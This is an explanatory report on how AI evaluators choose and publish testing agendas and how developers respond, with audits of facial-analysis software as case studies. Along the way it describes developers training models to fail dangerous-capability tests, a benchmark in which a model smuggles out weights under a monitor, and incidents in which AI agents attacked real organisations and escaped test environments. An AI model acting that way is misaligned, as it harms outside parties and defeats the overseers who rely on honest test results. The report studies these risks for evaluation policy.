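# Publishing evaluation agendas for AI systems and how developers respond

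## What an evaluation agenda contains and how much of it can be published

Governments, nonprofits, companies and universities test AI models to learn what the models can do and what harm they might cause. Any such tester is an evaluator, and the organisation that trains the model is the developer. An evaluation agenda is the list of capabilities, risks or audit topics that an evaluator intends to examine, with any order of priority it has stated. The evaluator has to decide how much of this list to share before testing. For example, a developer that knows its model will be tested for help with cyberattacks can repair a real weakness before release, but it can also prepare the model for the test without fixing the weakness.

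The same organisation can both develop and evaluate AI systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, counts developers among the organisations that evaluate AI systems. Advance notice matters mostly when the developer and the evaluator are separate. How much it matters also depends on how precisely the evaluator describes what it will test. A topic is a general subject of testing, such as "help with cyberattacks", while "find the flaw in this login page" is a question within that topic.

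*Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute (a British government body founded in 2023), lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. For cyber misuse, the institute discloses that it tests vulnerability research, reconnaissance and malware development, with a suite of more than 80 automated evaluations. For dual-use science, which concerns scientific skill that people could also use to cause harm, it gives a one-line definition and withholds the rest. The institute says it publishes the agenda to draw other researchers, funders and collaborators to these risks. It does not list changing what developers do as a reason for publishing, though it does seek safety improvements through the testing itself.

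The institute has given two reasons for withholding details, and they apply to different people. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) listed its topics but kept its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", which is a reason to withhold them from developers. The later agenda cites the sensitivity of the work, which is a reason to withhold details from the general public but would still allow a private briefing for the developer. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute still had to work out with companies how much to share so that they could trust its results and act on them, "without revealing our full testing methodology".

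### Five things to disclose or withhold

An evaluator can decide separately whether to publish its topics, test design, test content, thresholds and timing. For example, a government institute that plans to test whether a company's new model helps with finding exploitable flaws in software could announce that topic without publishing the tests.

Even if the institute publishes only the topic, the company learns where to look, and a narrower topic helps it more. If the institute announces "software flaws", the company can prepare for only those, whereas "cyber misuse" would also require it to think about reconnaissance and malware. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one cyber domain to another, so a poor score at finding flaws would be weak evidence of how much the model could help with the rest of an attack.

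Test design covers what the evaluator wants a test to measure and the evidence that scores do measure it. Here the institute wants to know whether a person with little training could use the model to break into an unfamiliar program. It uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must retrieve a string of text hidden in a target computer. Its evidence is an earlier study in which models with higher scores also gave novices more help. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls what a test is meant to measure the "measurement construct". This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including the EU, asks evaluators to define the construct precisely before they test, partly because the definition limits what they may claim afterwards.

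Test content consists of the prompts, tasks, answer keys and scoring rules. In the invented case, these are forty programs with planted flaws, the instructions given to the model, the forty hidden strings and a rule for partial credit. The distinction between content and design comes from Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They want evaluators to publish the design and keep the content private. Their model is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) takes much the same position, calling for openness about procedures, governance and validity testing, but not necessarily about the live questions.

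Scoring is hard to classify as something to publish or something to hide. Truong and colleagues list scoring criteria among the things to publish and, a page later, scoring thresholds among the things to hide. Their own example of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, shows the difficulty. Users constantly supply new prompts, so nobody can memorise the test, but the ranking formula is public and developers can optimise for it. Truong and colleagues also report the arguments for full openness and full secrecy. Advocates of full openness hold that any hidden part weakens outside oversight and favours insiders, and they would deal with leaked questions by continually adding new ones. Advocates of full secrecy consider an uncorrupted score more important than other researchers' ability to reproduce it. Full openness has a further drawback for tests of dangerous capabilities,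 since an answer key for forty break-ins would also show people how to carry them out.

A threshold is a level of capability or a score that triggers some consequence. For example, a model that solves at least twenty of the forty exercises might have to go through weeks of expert testing and a review before release. The AI Security Institute set a long-term goal of defining in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. Knowing the threshold in advance lets a company prepare safeguards, but it also gives a company whose model solves twenty-two exercises a strong incentive to have it fail three of them and avoid the extra testing and review.

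Timing means when the tests run and on which version of the model. It is hard to test without warning before release, because the company has to supply access, but the evaluator can keep the order of the tests secret. In the AI Security Institute's early plan, automated tests lasting a few days came first, and only worrying or surprising results led to slower work by human experts. A company that knows this also knows that unremarkable results in the first week may spare it the expert testing. Timing also affects whether the content stays secret, because a company could record any exercise the institute runs through the company's servers. The forty programs may therefore stay secret only until their first use, which is why the institute mentions guarantees that developers will not log the tests.

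An evaluator can commit to a plan before testing without making it public. The AI Security Institute writes its methods and draft reports before it receives a model, which it compares to preregistration in science. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, mentions publishing a hash of a private preregistration, a short code computed from the document that changes with practically any edit. The evaluator posts the code before testing and the plan afterwards, and anyone can recompute the code from the plan to check that it matches. The developer doesn't see the plan early but gets some protection against an evaluator that picks its criteria after seeing the scores.

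### Seeing the items and practising the task

Contamination is the presence of test content in a model's training data. If some of the forty programs had leaked onto the internet and into the company's training set, the model might reproduce solutions it could not have found on its own. Truong and colleagues recall an early sign of contamination in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

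Even if no test items leak, a developer could read the published design, write a thousand programs of its own with planted flaws, and train its model on capture-the-flag exercises until it is good at them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training without using the test's own items. A developer also does this, less directly, when it uses benchmark scores to choose its mix of training data.

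They do not regard the practice as cheating, and they doubt that anyone can reliably detect or forbid it, though they found its effect large enough to distort comparisons between models. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had done so had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way. The analogy suits a contest better than a safety test, because the race in Mexico City was the event itself, whereas forty exercises stand in for attacks that happen elsewhere. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a capability from a task, which is one specification of a problem. Practice on the task may build the capability or only teach the conventions of the exercise.

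A developer may want its model to score low on a test for dangerous capabilities. It could then train the model to refuse or fail anything that looks like a capture-the-flag exercise. The AI Security Institute notes a concern that systems might in future be manipulated to fail specific tests, so the results would no longer represent what the systems can do.

Evaluators can sequester test data, which means keeping it where developers cannot see it or train on it. This prevents contamination, but developers can still practise for the test if they know its topic and format. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a NIST programme launched in July 2026 withholds its test data from developers but names its subjects, including genomics. A developer can therefore practise on genomics. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation*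 that the incentive to specialise in known tasks "persists even with perfect contamination controls". They propose randomised evaluation, in which the evaluator draws topics or tasks at random so that developers cannot know beforehand which will count.

Not everyone uses the words this way. *Task Contamination* (2023) applies its title phrase to models that saw training examples of a task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science groups training on a benchmark's "contents or formats" together as contamination risk, but its recommendation to keep questions or answers private addresses only the contents.

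### Three responses to a published topic

When the institute announces that it will test whether a model helps users find software flaws, the company can respond by reducing the underlying risk. It might train the model to refuse attackers however they phrase the request, and monitor accounts for signs of an attack in progress. If the topic is a useful ability, such as medical reasoning, the company can build that ability into the model.

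A model may improve on what a test measures and nothing else. It would then refuse anything resembling a capture-the-flag exercise but still help a user who presents the same task as routine debugging.

The company can also move effort away from topics the institute did not list. For example, engineers working on fraud or phishing might join the software-flaw team, leaving their earlier work stalled. This can happen even if the company addresses software flaws in good faith. It reduces coverage, which is the share of important capabilities or risks that a test or a developer's work addresses.

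A score on the announced test can improve under all of these responses, so an evaluator can't use it to tell them apart. The evaluator would need results on three kinds of test from before and after the announcement.

| Developer's response | New exercises of the announced kind | Different tests of the same topic | Topics not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces the risk or builds the ability | Better | Better | Earlier trend continues |
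| Improves only on what the test measures | Better | Little change | Earlier trend continues |
| Moves effort away from unlisted topics | Probably better | Depends on how the effort was used | Worse than the earlier trend |

Contamination would produce a different pattern, in which results improve on the old exercises but not on new ones of the same kind. In practice, developers will often mix these responses, so the patterns will be harder to tell apart.

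Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, try to measure something close to this. They generate private tests from newly posted research papers, use them once and then release them. If a model scores higher on public tests than on private tests in the same field, they treat the gap as a sign of contamination. They treat uneven results across the private tests as a sign of "biased overtraining", meaning that the developer improved the model in the tested domain at the expense of others. But the private tests have their own format, such as putting shuffled sentences back in order, so the gap may reflect practice with the public format as well as leaked items. A model's results can also be uneven because its customers mostly want code. Showing that an announcement caused the unevenness would require results from before the announcement.

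The column for unlisted topics is the hardest to fill in, because an evaluator that left a topic off its agenda may well have no test for it.

### What kinds of evidence exist

The ideal study would follow developers before and after an evaluator announced an agenda, and compare listed topics with similar unlisted ones. Few studies examine an AI evaluation agenda that was announced in advance, so most of the evidence has to come from related cases.

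Repeated audits are probably the closest comparison to publishing an evaluation agenda. A developer that has been through one audit can guess the topics of the next, but it is also reacting to published results and embarrassment. Public benchmarks offer far more data: Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models. But a public benchmark usually discloses the questions along with the topic, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of disclosing the topic. Developers also want high scores on public benchmarks, whereas they may want low scores on a test for dangerous help. Evidence from other inspected industries can show what happens when inspectors give more or less notice, but factories and schools are very different from AI models.

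A theoretical model can isolate the effect of disclosure exactly, under its own assumptions. Truong and colleagues prove in *Strategic Evaluation* that an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter and scores AI systems on a fixed, published set cannot guarantee the best outcome for society. The developer in their model cares only about its published score. Actual developers also have customers, regulators and staff with their own views, any of whom might keep work going on a topic that no evaluator has listed.

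## How evaluators choose and rank what to test

An evaluation agenda usually begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with an AI system, what steps they would take, and which of those steps the system would make easier. The evaluator turns its threat models into candidate topics, ranks them, builds tests for the ones it keeps, and revises the list as models and priorities change. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has described most of this process publicly, so its May 2025 agenda is the clearest example. Judging by the index of posts on its blog, AISI had published no newer agenda by late October 2026.

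### From threat models to candidate topics

For cyber misuse, the institute's staff work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to identify scenarios in which AI could lead to serious harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They then define the capabilities a model would need in each scenario and how much expertise a user would need to elicit them. For crime, they work with the Home Office and law enforcement to look for cases where a model gives a criminal much more help than the internet or the dark web already does. This comparison can rule out many candidates. For example, a model that explains a well-known tax fraud adds little if a web search turns up the same explanation, even though its answer may look alarming.

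Loss of human control over an AI system is harder to model because there are few real cases to study. The institute borrows two methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In system-theoretic process analysis, they ask how each control on a system could be inadequate even if no component breaks.

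The institute's researchers also sketch "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting, and look for where those arguments would fail. For example, a developer's argument might rely on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. That argument would fail if the model could plan without writing its plan down, so the institute expects to test for hidden reasoning, among other capabilities.

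Outsiders can rarely check these threat models. The AI Security Institute noted in 2024 that detailed models often require highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. In the later agenda, it says it is uncertain which kinds of crime AI is most likely to expand.

### How the UK institute ranks its candidates

The AI Security Institute names three factors that it considers when it sets priorities:

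- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security
- whether the most advanced AI makes the risk particularly worse
- whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver solutions

These factors led to the institute's six risk domains, which run from cyber misuse to human influence. The institute numbers the domains but doesn't say the order is a ranking.

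The institute has not published a scoring of this kind, so this example is illustrative. Suppose it has to choose between testing whether a model can help someone attack a water company's control systems and testing whether a model gives worse medical answers to people who write in Welsh.

The attack on the water company could affect a whole region and is a matter of national security. Advanced AI increases the risk because an attacker needs help through a long series of steps, and weaker models tend to fail partway. Unlike most universities, the institute also has partners in the security services who know how such attacks happen.

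The Welsh medical answers rank lower. The harm could be serious for some patients, but it doesn't threaten national security. More advanced models might well narrow the gap between languages. A university with Welsh-speaking doctors could run the study without any secret information. Based on these factors, the institute would put the water company on its list and leave the Welsh answers to someone else.

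That result depends partly on the fact that none of the three factors covers how likely the harm is. The institute does say elsewhere in the agenda that it gathers views on how prevalent emerging risks are. An AI-assisted attack on a water company may never happen, while Welsh-speaking patients may already be getting worse answers. The institute also publishes no weights for the factors, so an outsider can't predict what it would do with a topic that is severe but poorly suited to a government body. The Welsh study may also never be run, even though a university could do it.

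*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* covers fit in more detail. It proposes nine criteria for deciding who should build an evaluation: the government, the government with contractors, third parties with grants, or the AI companies themselves. This separates the choice of what to test from the choice of who builds the test, which the institute's third factor partly combines. A government could put a topic on its agenda because it matters, then pay someone better qualified to build the tests.

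### From a topic to a set of tests

A topic such as autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself across the internet, is too broad for a single test. The AI Security Institute breaks it into sub-capabilities and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows link each capability to the smaller ones it depends on and never form a loop. To replicate, for example, a system would need a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. To get them, it might have to move a large file out of a secure network without setting off an alarm.

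The team keeps dividing until it reaches abilities it can test. For replication, this led to a benchmark of 50 tasks. In one, a model has to smuggle out a model's weights while it completes a legitimate job, and another language model checks for suspicious behaviour.

This method lets the institute track progress on the parts before any model can manage the whole. It can also mislead, because a model that passes every part may still fail to put them together. Partly for this reason, the institute planned longer exercises, and in early 2026 it tested seven language models on two simulated networks that require long sequences of attacks. According to a later AISI post, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

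If an evaluator publishes such a breakdown, a developer can see which steps the evaluator considers essential and concentrate on blocking one of them. Blocking that step reduces the real risk if attackers have no way around it, but otherwise it mostly reduces the evaluation score.

The effort a test takes also affects which topics get serious attention. Under the tiered plan it described in 2024, the AI Security Institute starts with quick automated tests. If the results suggest a relevant increase in capability, it follows up with a week or two of partly manual work. It reserves expert testing, which takes several weeks and can include studies comparing people with and without AI help, for large jumps in capability or concerning findings.

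Under this system, a topic gets deep study mainly if an automated test has raised concern first. The institute acknowledged that these tests might produce false negatives. A topic without a good automated test is therefore at a disadvantage, even if its formal ranking is high.

Evaluators have begun to set rules for these trade-offs. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises a proposal by EU staff to judge each evaluation on its informational value and its burden. An evaluator would first ask whether a test reveals enough about a specific risk, then whether a less demanding test could reveal about as much, and finally whether the information justifies the burden. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute advises evaluators to establish what decision their work will inform,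 for whom, and which results would change the next step. Evaluators who followed this advice strictly would give low priority to testing for a very serious risk if no result could change what anyone does about it.

### How the list changes

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute listed four areas to test: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. It used an international scientific report to help identify the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and preferred work that suited a government and did not duplicate efforts elsewhere. By May 2025 it had made criminal misuse a separate domain, added societal resilience as a line of research, and moved safeguards from the testing list to a separate programme on solutions. Its stated criteria now included a link to the most advanced AI and no longer included avoiding duplication.

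The institute says its programme has changed in response to AI capabilities, risks, and "government and international priorities". Some changes were visible in advance. For example, the 2025 agenda mentioned AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an emerging area, and in December 2025 the institute published its approach to the problem.

An accident can lead evaluators to add a test sooner than a revised agenda would. In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation at the institute, AI agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and then, in September, reported on a new evaluation of whether models carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services the target relies on. A month later it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during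 the incident. The order of events suggests that the incident influenced the new evaluation, though the institute may already have been planning it.

This did not require a new domain in the published agenda, because "autonomous systems" already covered harmful action without human oversight. The agenda's broad topics therefore gave developers limited notice of the specific tests.

The institute's publications also suggest which items on the list it prioritizes. Between February and July 2026, at least seven posts on the AISI blog were about AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, while two came from its human influence team. Post counts are an imperfect guide to how the institute spends its time, because it keeps much of its work on dual-use science private. Still, a developer that read both the blog and the agenda would have had good reason to prepare for cyber tests first.

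### How other bodies set their lists

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) came from a conference in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It groups research problems under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Experts who disagree about which danger is greatest can all accept a list like this. It is less useful to an evaluator with a limited budget, because agreeing that problems deserve research does not determine which ones to test for first.

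Governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on a procedure in their July 2026 guidance but left the choice of topics to each evaluator. Under the guidance, evaluators should decide why they are testing, define what a test measures, and acknowledge what they exclude. The guidance mainly covers automated tests of capability, and excludes studies of whether AI helps people do harmful things and tests of how models tend to behave. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to the network's work, adds that evaluators should state which opportunities or risks a test addresses and what kind of use it represents.

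The network's members have had to agree on topics for their joint tests of models. The European Commission reports that their third joint exercise, on AI agents, covered cybersecurity as one priority area and fraud and leaks of sensitive information as the other.

A topic can also carry legal or quasi-legal duties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks under the Code:

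- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. These duties apply only to developers of general-purpose models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025). A developer that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it to an acceptable level before going further (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The British agenda creates no such duty. The EU list also leads to new tests. The Commission's AI Office has hired a consortium to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and one of its members, SecureBio, will build the biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026).

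Developers set topics themselves in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and manage severe risks. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has written a sample framework for a hypothetical developer. It draws mainly on the third draft of the EU Code and secondarily on METR's "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies", a comparison of developers' published policies. The sample names the same four risks as the Code, but because it draws on the Code, the match does not show that developers would have reached the same list independently.

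A safety framework may reveal little about how the developer ranked its risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 50% for prioritising severe and probable risks. The developer had written that it continually assesses severity and likelihood and applies its framework to the highest-priority risks, but it had published no assessments that readers could use to check this. The same developer scored 0% for defining a method of risk modelling.

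Someone also has to decide what an auditor will examine. In July 2026, Illinois adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which concerns models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an annual independent audit of whether large developers comply with the law. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic-risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and risks from a developer's own use of its models.

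The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the audits more broadly in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, saying that they examine "model risks and mitigations" and begin on 1 January 2028. This difference could matter a lot, because an auditor that only checks compliance would compare a developer's conduct with the framework the developer wrote, and might never look at a risk missing from it. An auditor that examines model risks directly could find the omission.

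President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page document, on 29 September 2026. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits companies to monitoring "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to ensuring that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the hacking commitment to recent incidents at three of the companies. Anthropic, for instance, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

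Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that an external auditor will check whether the companies' controls work, but that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

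The British, European and American lists overlap most on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological threats:

| Topic | British agenda | EU Code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Compulsory | Named |
| Chemical and biological threats | Listed under dual-use science | Compulsory | Named |
| Loss of human control | Listed under autonomous systems | Compulsory | Partly, through alignment and unintended access |
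| Manipulation of people | Listed under human influence | Compulsory | Not named |
| Crime such as fraud | Listed | Not among the four compulsory risks | Not named |
| Disruption of jobs and markets | Listed under societal resilience | Not among the four compulsory risks | Not named |
| Bias and unequal performance | Not listed | Not among the four compulsory risks | Not named |

The overlap is only modest evidence that these topics matter most, because the people who write such lists read the same reports and attend the same meetings. National security risks are also the easiest for a government to justify studying.

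### What the lists leave out

If governments leave testing for bias and unequal performance to others, it matters whether others do it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this, though it examines what developers and outside researchers reported about AI models rather than agendas announced in advance.

The researchers examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. For each subject, a report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail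 to understand the results in context. The scores measure how much organisations reported, not how good their tests were. The researchers also interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations, and scored lower on all seven subjects. Some of this gap probably comes from how the team collected its sources. It found third-party papers by searching for each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, whereas a developer's report could score zero on every subject it did not mention. The high third-party score shows that outsiders who study these subjects report them thoroughly, but they concentrated on popular models from the US and China.

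Outside researchers cover bias and unequal performance, so someone might well test how a widely used model answers medical questions in Welsh. But they had published almost nothing about the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the subject. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because only developers know whom they employ and on what terms. An evaluator that skips a topic to avoid duplicating others' work would first need to check that others have covered it.

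Government institutes did not fill the gap either. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluation reports from the British institute and the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

One reason evaluators omit topics is political mandate. When the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Developers respond to politics too. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that bias was not a priority and that the company downplayed it "given the current political climate". Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad.

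Ease of measurement also affects what evaluators test. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the most consistently reported subject, which one interviewee attributed to people knowing more about how to measure it than the other subjects. Another pointed out that companies already treat toxic output as a risk to their reputation, which would also encourage testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate tests can similarly push evaluators towards things a machine can easily score, even if these are poor substitutes for what they wanted to measure. Its recommendation that most evaluators begin by surveying existing public benchmarks could reinforce this bias, because neglected subjects will have few benchmarks.

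Difficulty can't explain every gap. Average scores for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The earlier figure comes from only four models, but it shows that developers could report on the subject in detail when they chose to. Scores for bias reporting fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the third.

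Testing also costs money and staff time. A non-profit interviewee mentioned a lack of researchers for social-impact evaluations, and the AI Security Institute considers human studies too slow to cover every domain of concern. Regulators face the same limit. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the EU Code's working groups supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

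Secrecy can make a topic look neglected when an evaluator is testing it. The British institute doesn't publish all of its research objectives, so developers and researchers can't tell whether it is working on a subject missing from its published agenda.

### Who can object to a list

The AI Security Institute says it may expand its research objectives after consulting subject experts, and that it gathers views on emerging risks from governments, society and national security bodies. It also regularly discusses control measures with developers. But it describes no formal procedure for a developer, or a group that thinks its concerns are missing, to challenge the choice of topics and receive an answer.

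The EU provided a more formal route. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) reproduces a form that let participants in the drafting process comment on a section called "Taxonomy of systemic risks". The taxonomy in the first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, but neither is among the four compulsory risks in the final Code.

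It is harder to establish that objections caused the change. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that its drafters refined the commitments and measures after reviewing feedback, but it does not connect any comment to the list of risks. If objections had an effect, they shortened the compulsory list. Consultation may therefore be a poor way to broaden coverage, especially if the companies that would have to do the testing take part.

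Those companies have even more influence under the White House accord, because they signed it and agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that smaller companies have no say in rules that may eventually govern them. It also asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's internal controls are "robust", as the accord puts it. The minimum standards due in January could partly answer that question, but the companies that have committed to putting those standards in place are the same ones that auditors will examine.

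## What developers changed when they knew what would be examined

Developers' responses to a known evaluation topic are best documented in two cases: audits of facial analysis software between 2017 and 2019, and an index, first published in 2023, of how much AI developers disclose. The facial analysis companies were also reacting to an audit that had exposed their failures. The index is closer to an agenda announced in advance, because all its questions are public, but it scores companies' disclosure rather than the safety of their models.

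### Gender classification in facial analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++). Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces (about 80% in one and 86% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of parliamentarians. In this set, 46% of the faces are darker-skinned and 45% are women. In May 2017 the products made very few mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified as many as 35% of darker-skinned women.

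The auditors sent the companies the paper, with company names removed, on 19 December 2017 and told them when it would come out. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and the small face recognition firm Kairos. The "gap" in the table below is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups a product handled best and worst. The four groups are darker-skinned women and men, and lighter-skinned women and men.

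| Company | In the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | About 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | About 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | About 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

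All three companies in the first audit had released new versions. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, while their rates on lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, barely changed. Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

The companies couldn't train on the test images because the auditors had not shared them. But the paper explained how to build a similar set, and IBM tested its software on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. A likely reason is that IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. A developer that knows the test design can therefore report a much better result than the evaluator just by changing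 the scoring.

IBM also responded fastest, releasing a new version after 66 days, in time for Buolamwini to present the updated results alongside the original ones. Microsoft and Megvii took just over six months. IBM must have started work before most of the publicity, so press coverage can't be the whole explanation, although the company knew coverage was likely.

General progress is harder to rule out. Software that fails mostly on one group has the most room to improve on that group, so better training data or methods could have narrowed the gap without any audit. The two added companies, Amazon and Kairos, provide some evidence against this, because their results in August 2018 look more like the other three companies' results from 2017. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. They also weren't a random sample,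 since Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon after learning that police used its software, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit.

Kairos had known about the problem for months, and its software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. This suggests that knowing about a problem is not enough to make a company fix it quickly, at least when the company is small and the auditors had not named it.

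IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is the best evidence that it influenced them. Competition probably added to the pressure, since any company that failed to improve would have looked worse than the other two. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, which may have helped the findings reach the right people there but would not explain the changes at IBM and Megvii.

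### Tasks that the audits had not covered

The same kind of software can also estimate a person's age, detect a smile or recognise a celebrity. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of these tasks and gender classification, run in October 2019. The dataset, CelebSET, contains ten smiling and ten unsmiling photographs of each of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. The tests covered software from Microsoft, which had been in the first gender audit, Amazon, which had been in the second, and Clarifai, which had been in neither. An age estimate counted as correct if it was within eight years of the person's age.

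The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst groups.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the gap in gender classification on photographs that neither earlier audit had used, so their improvement was not limited to the original test images. Amazon's change was especially large, since its gap had been 31 points fourteen months earlier. That earlier figure comes from a different dataset, and celebrities may be easier to classify than parliamentarians. But Clarifai had a gap of 19 points on the same celebrities, so the new photographs were not easy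 for every system.

On age, both audited companies had gaps of almost 30 points, and darker-skinned women were again the worst-served group. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks the audits cover. Their results fit that explanation but do not establish it, because nobody had measured the age gaps before the gender audits. Age is also harder to classify than gender. Microsoft got 74% of ages right overall and Amazon 58%, compared with more than 99% for gender.

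The ages of the people in the dataset may account for part of Microsoft's gap in age estimation. Its software did best on lighter-skinned women, who were 32 on average, and worst on darker-skinned women, who were 37. This explanation works less well for Amazon, whose software did best on lighter-skinned men, who were 39 on average. The firmest conclusion is that whatever Microsoft and Amazon did to fix gender classification did not also fix age estimation.

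Later tests found large racial differences on another task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. A 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms, which Raji and Buolamwini cite in an updated version of their paper, found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

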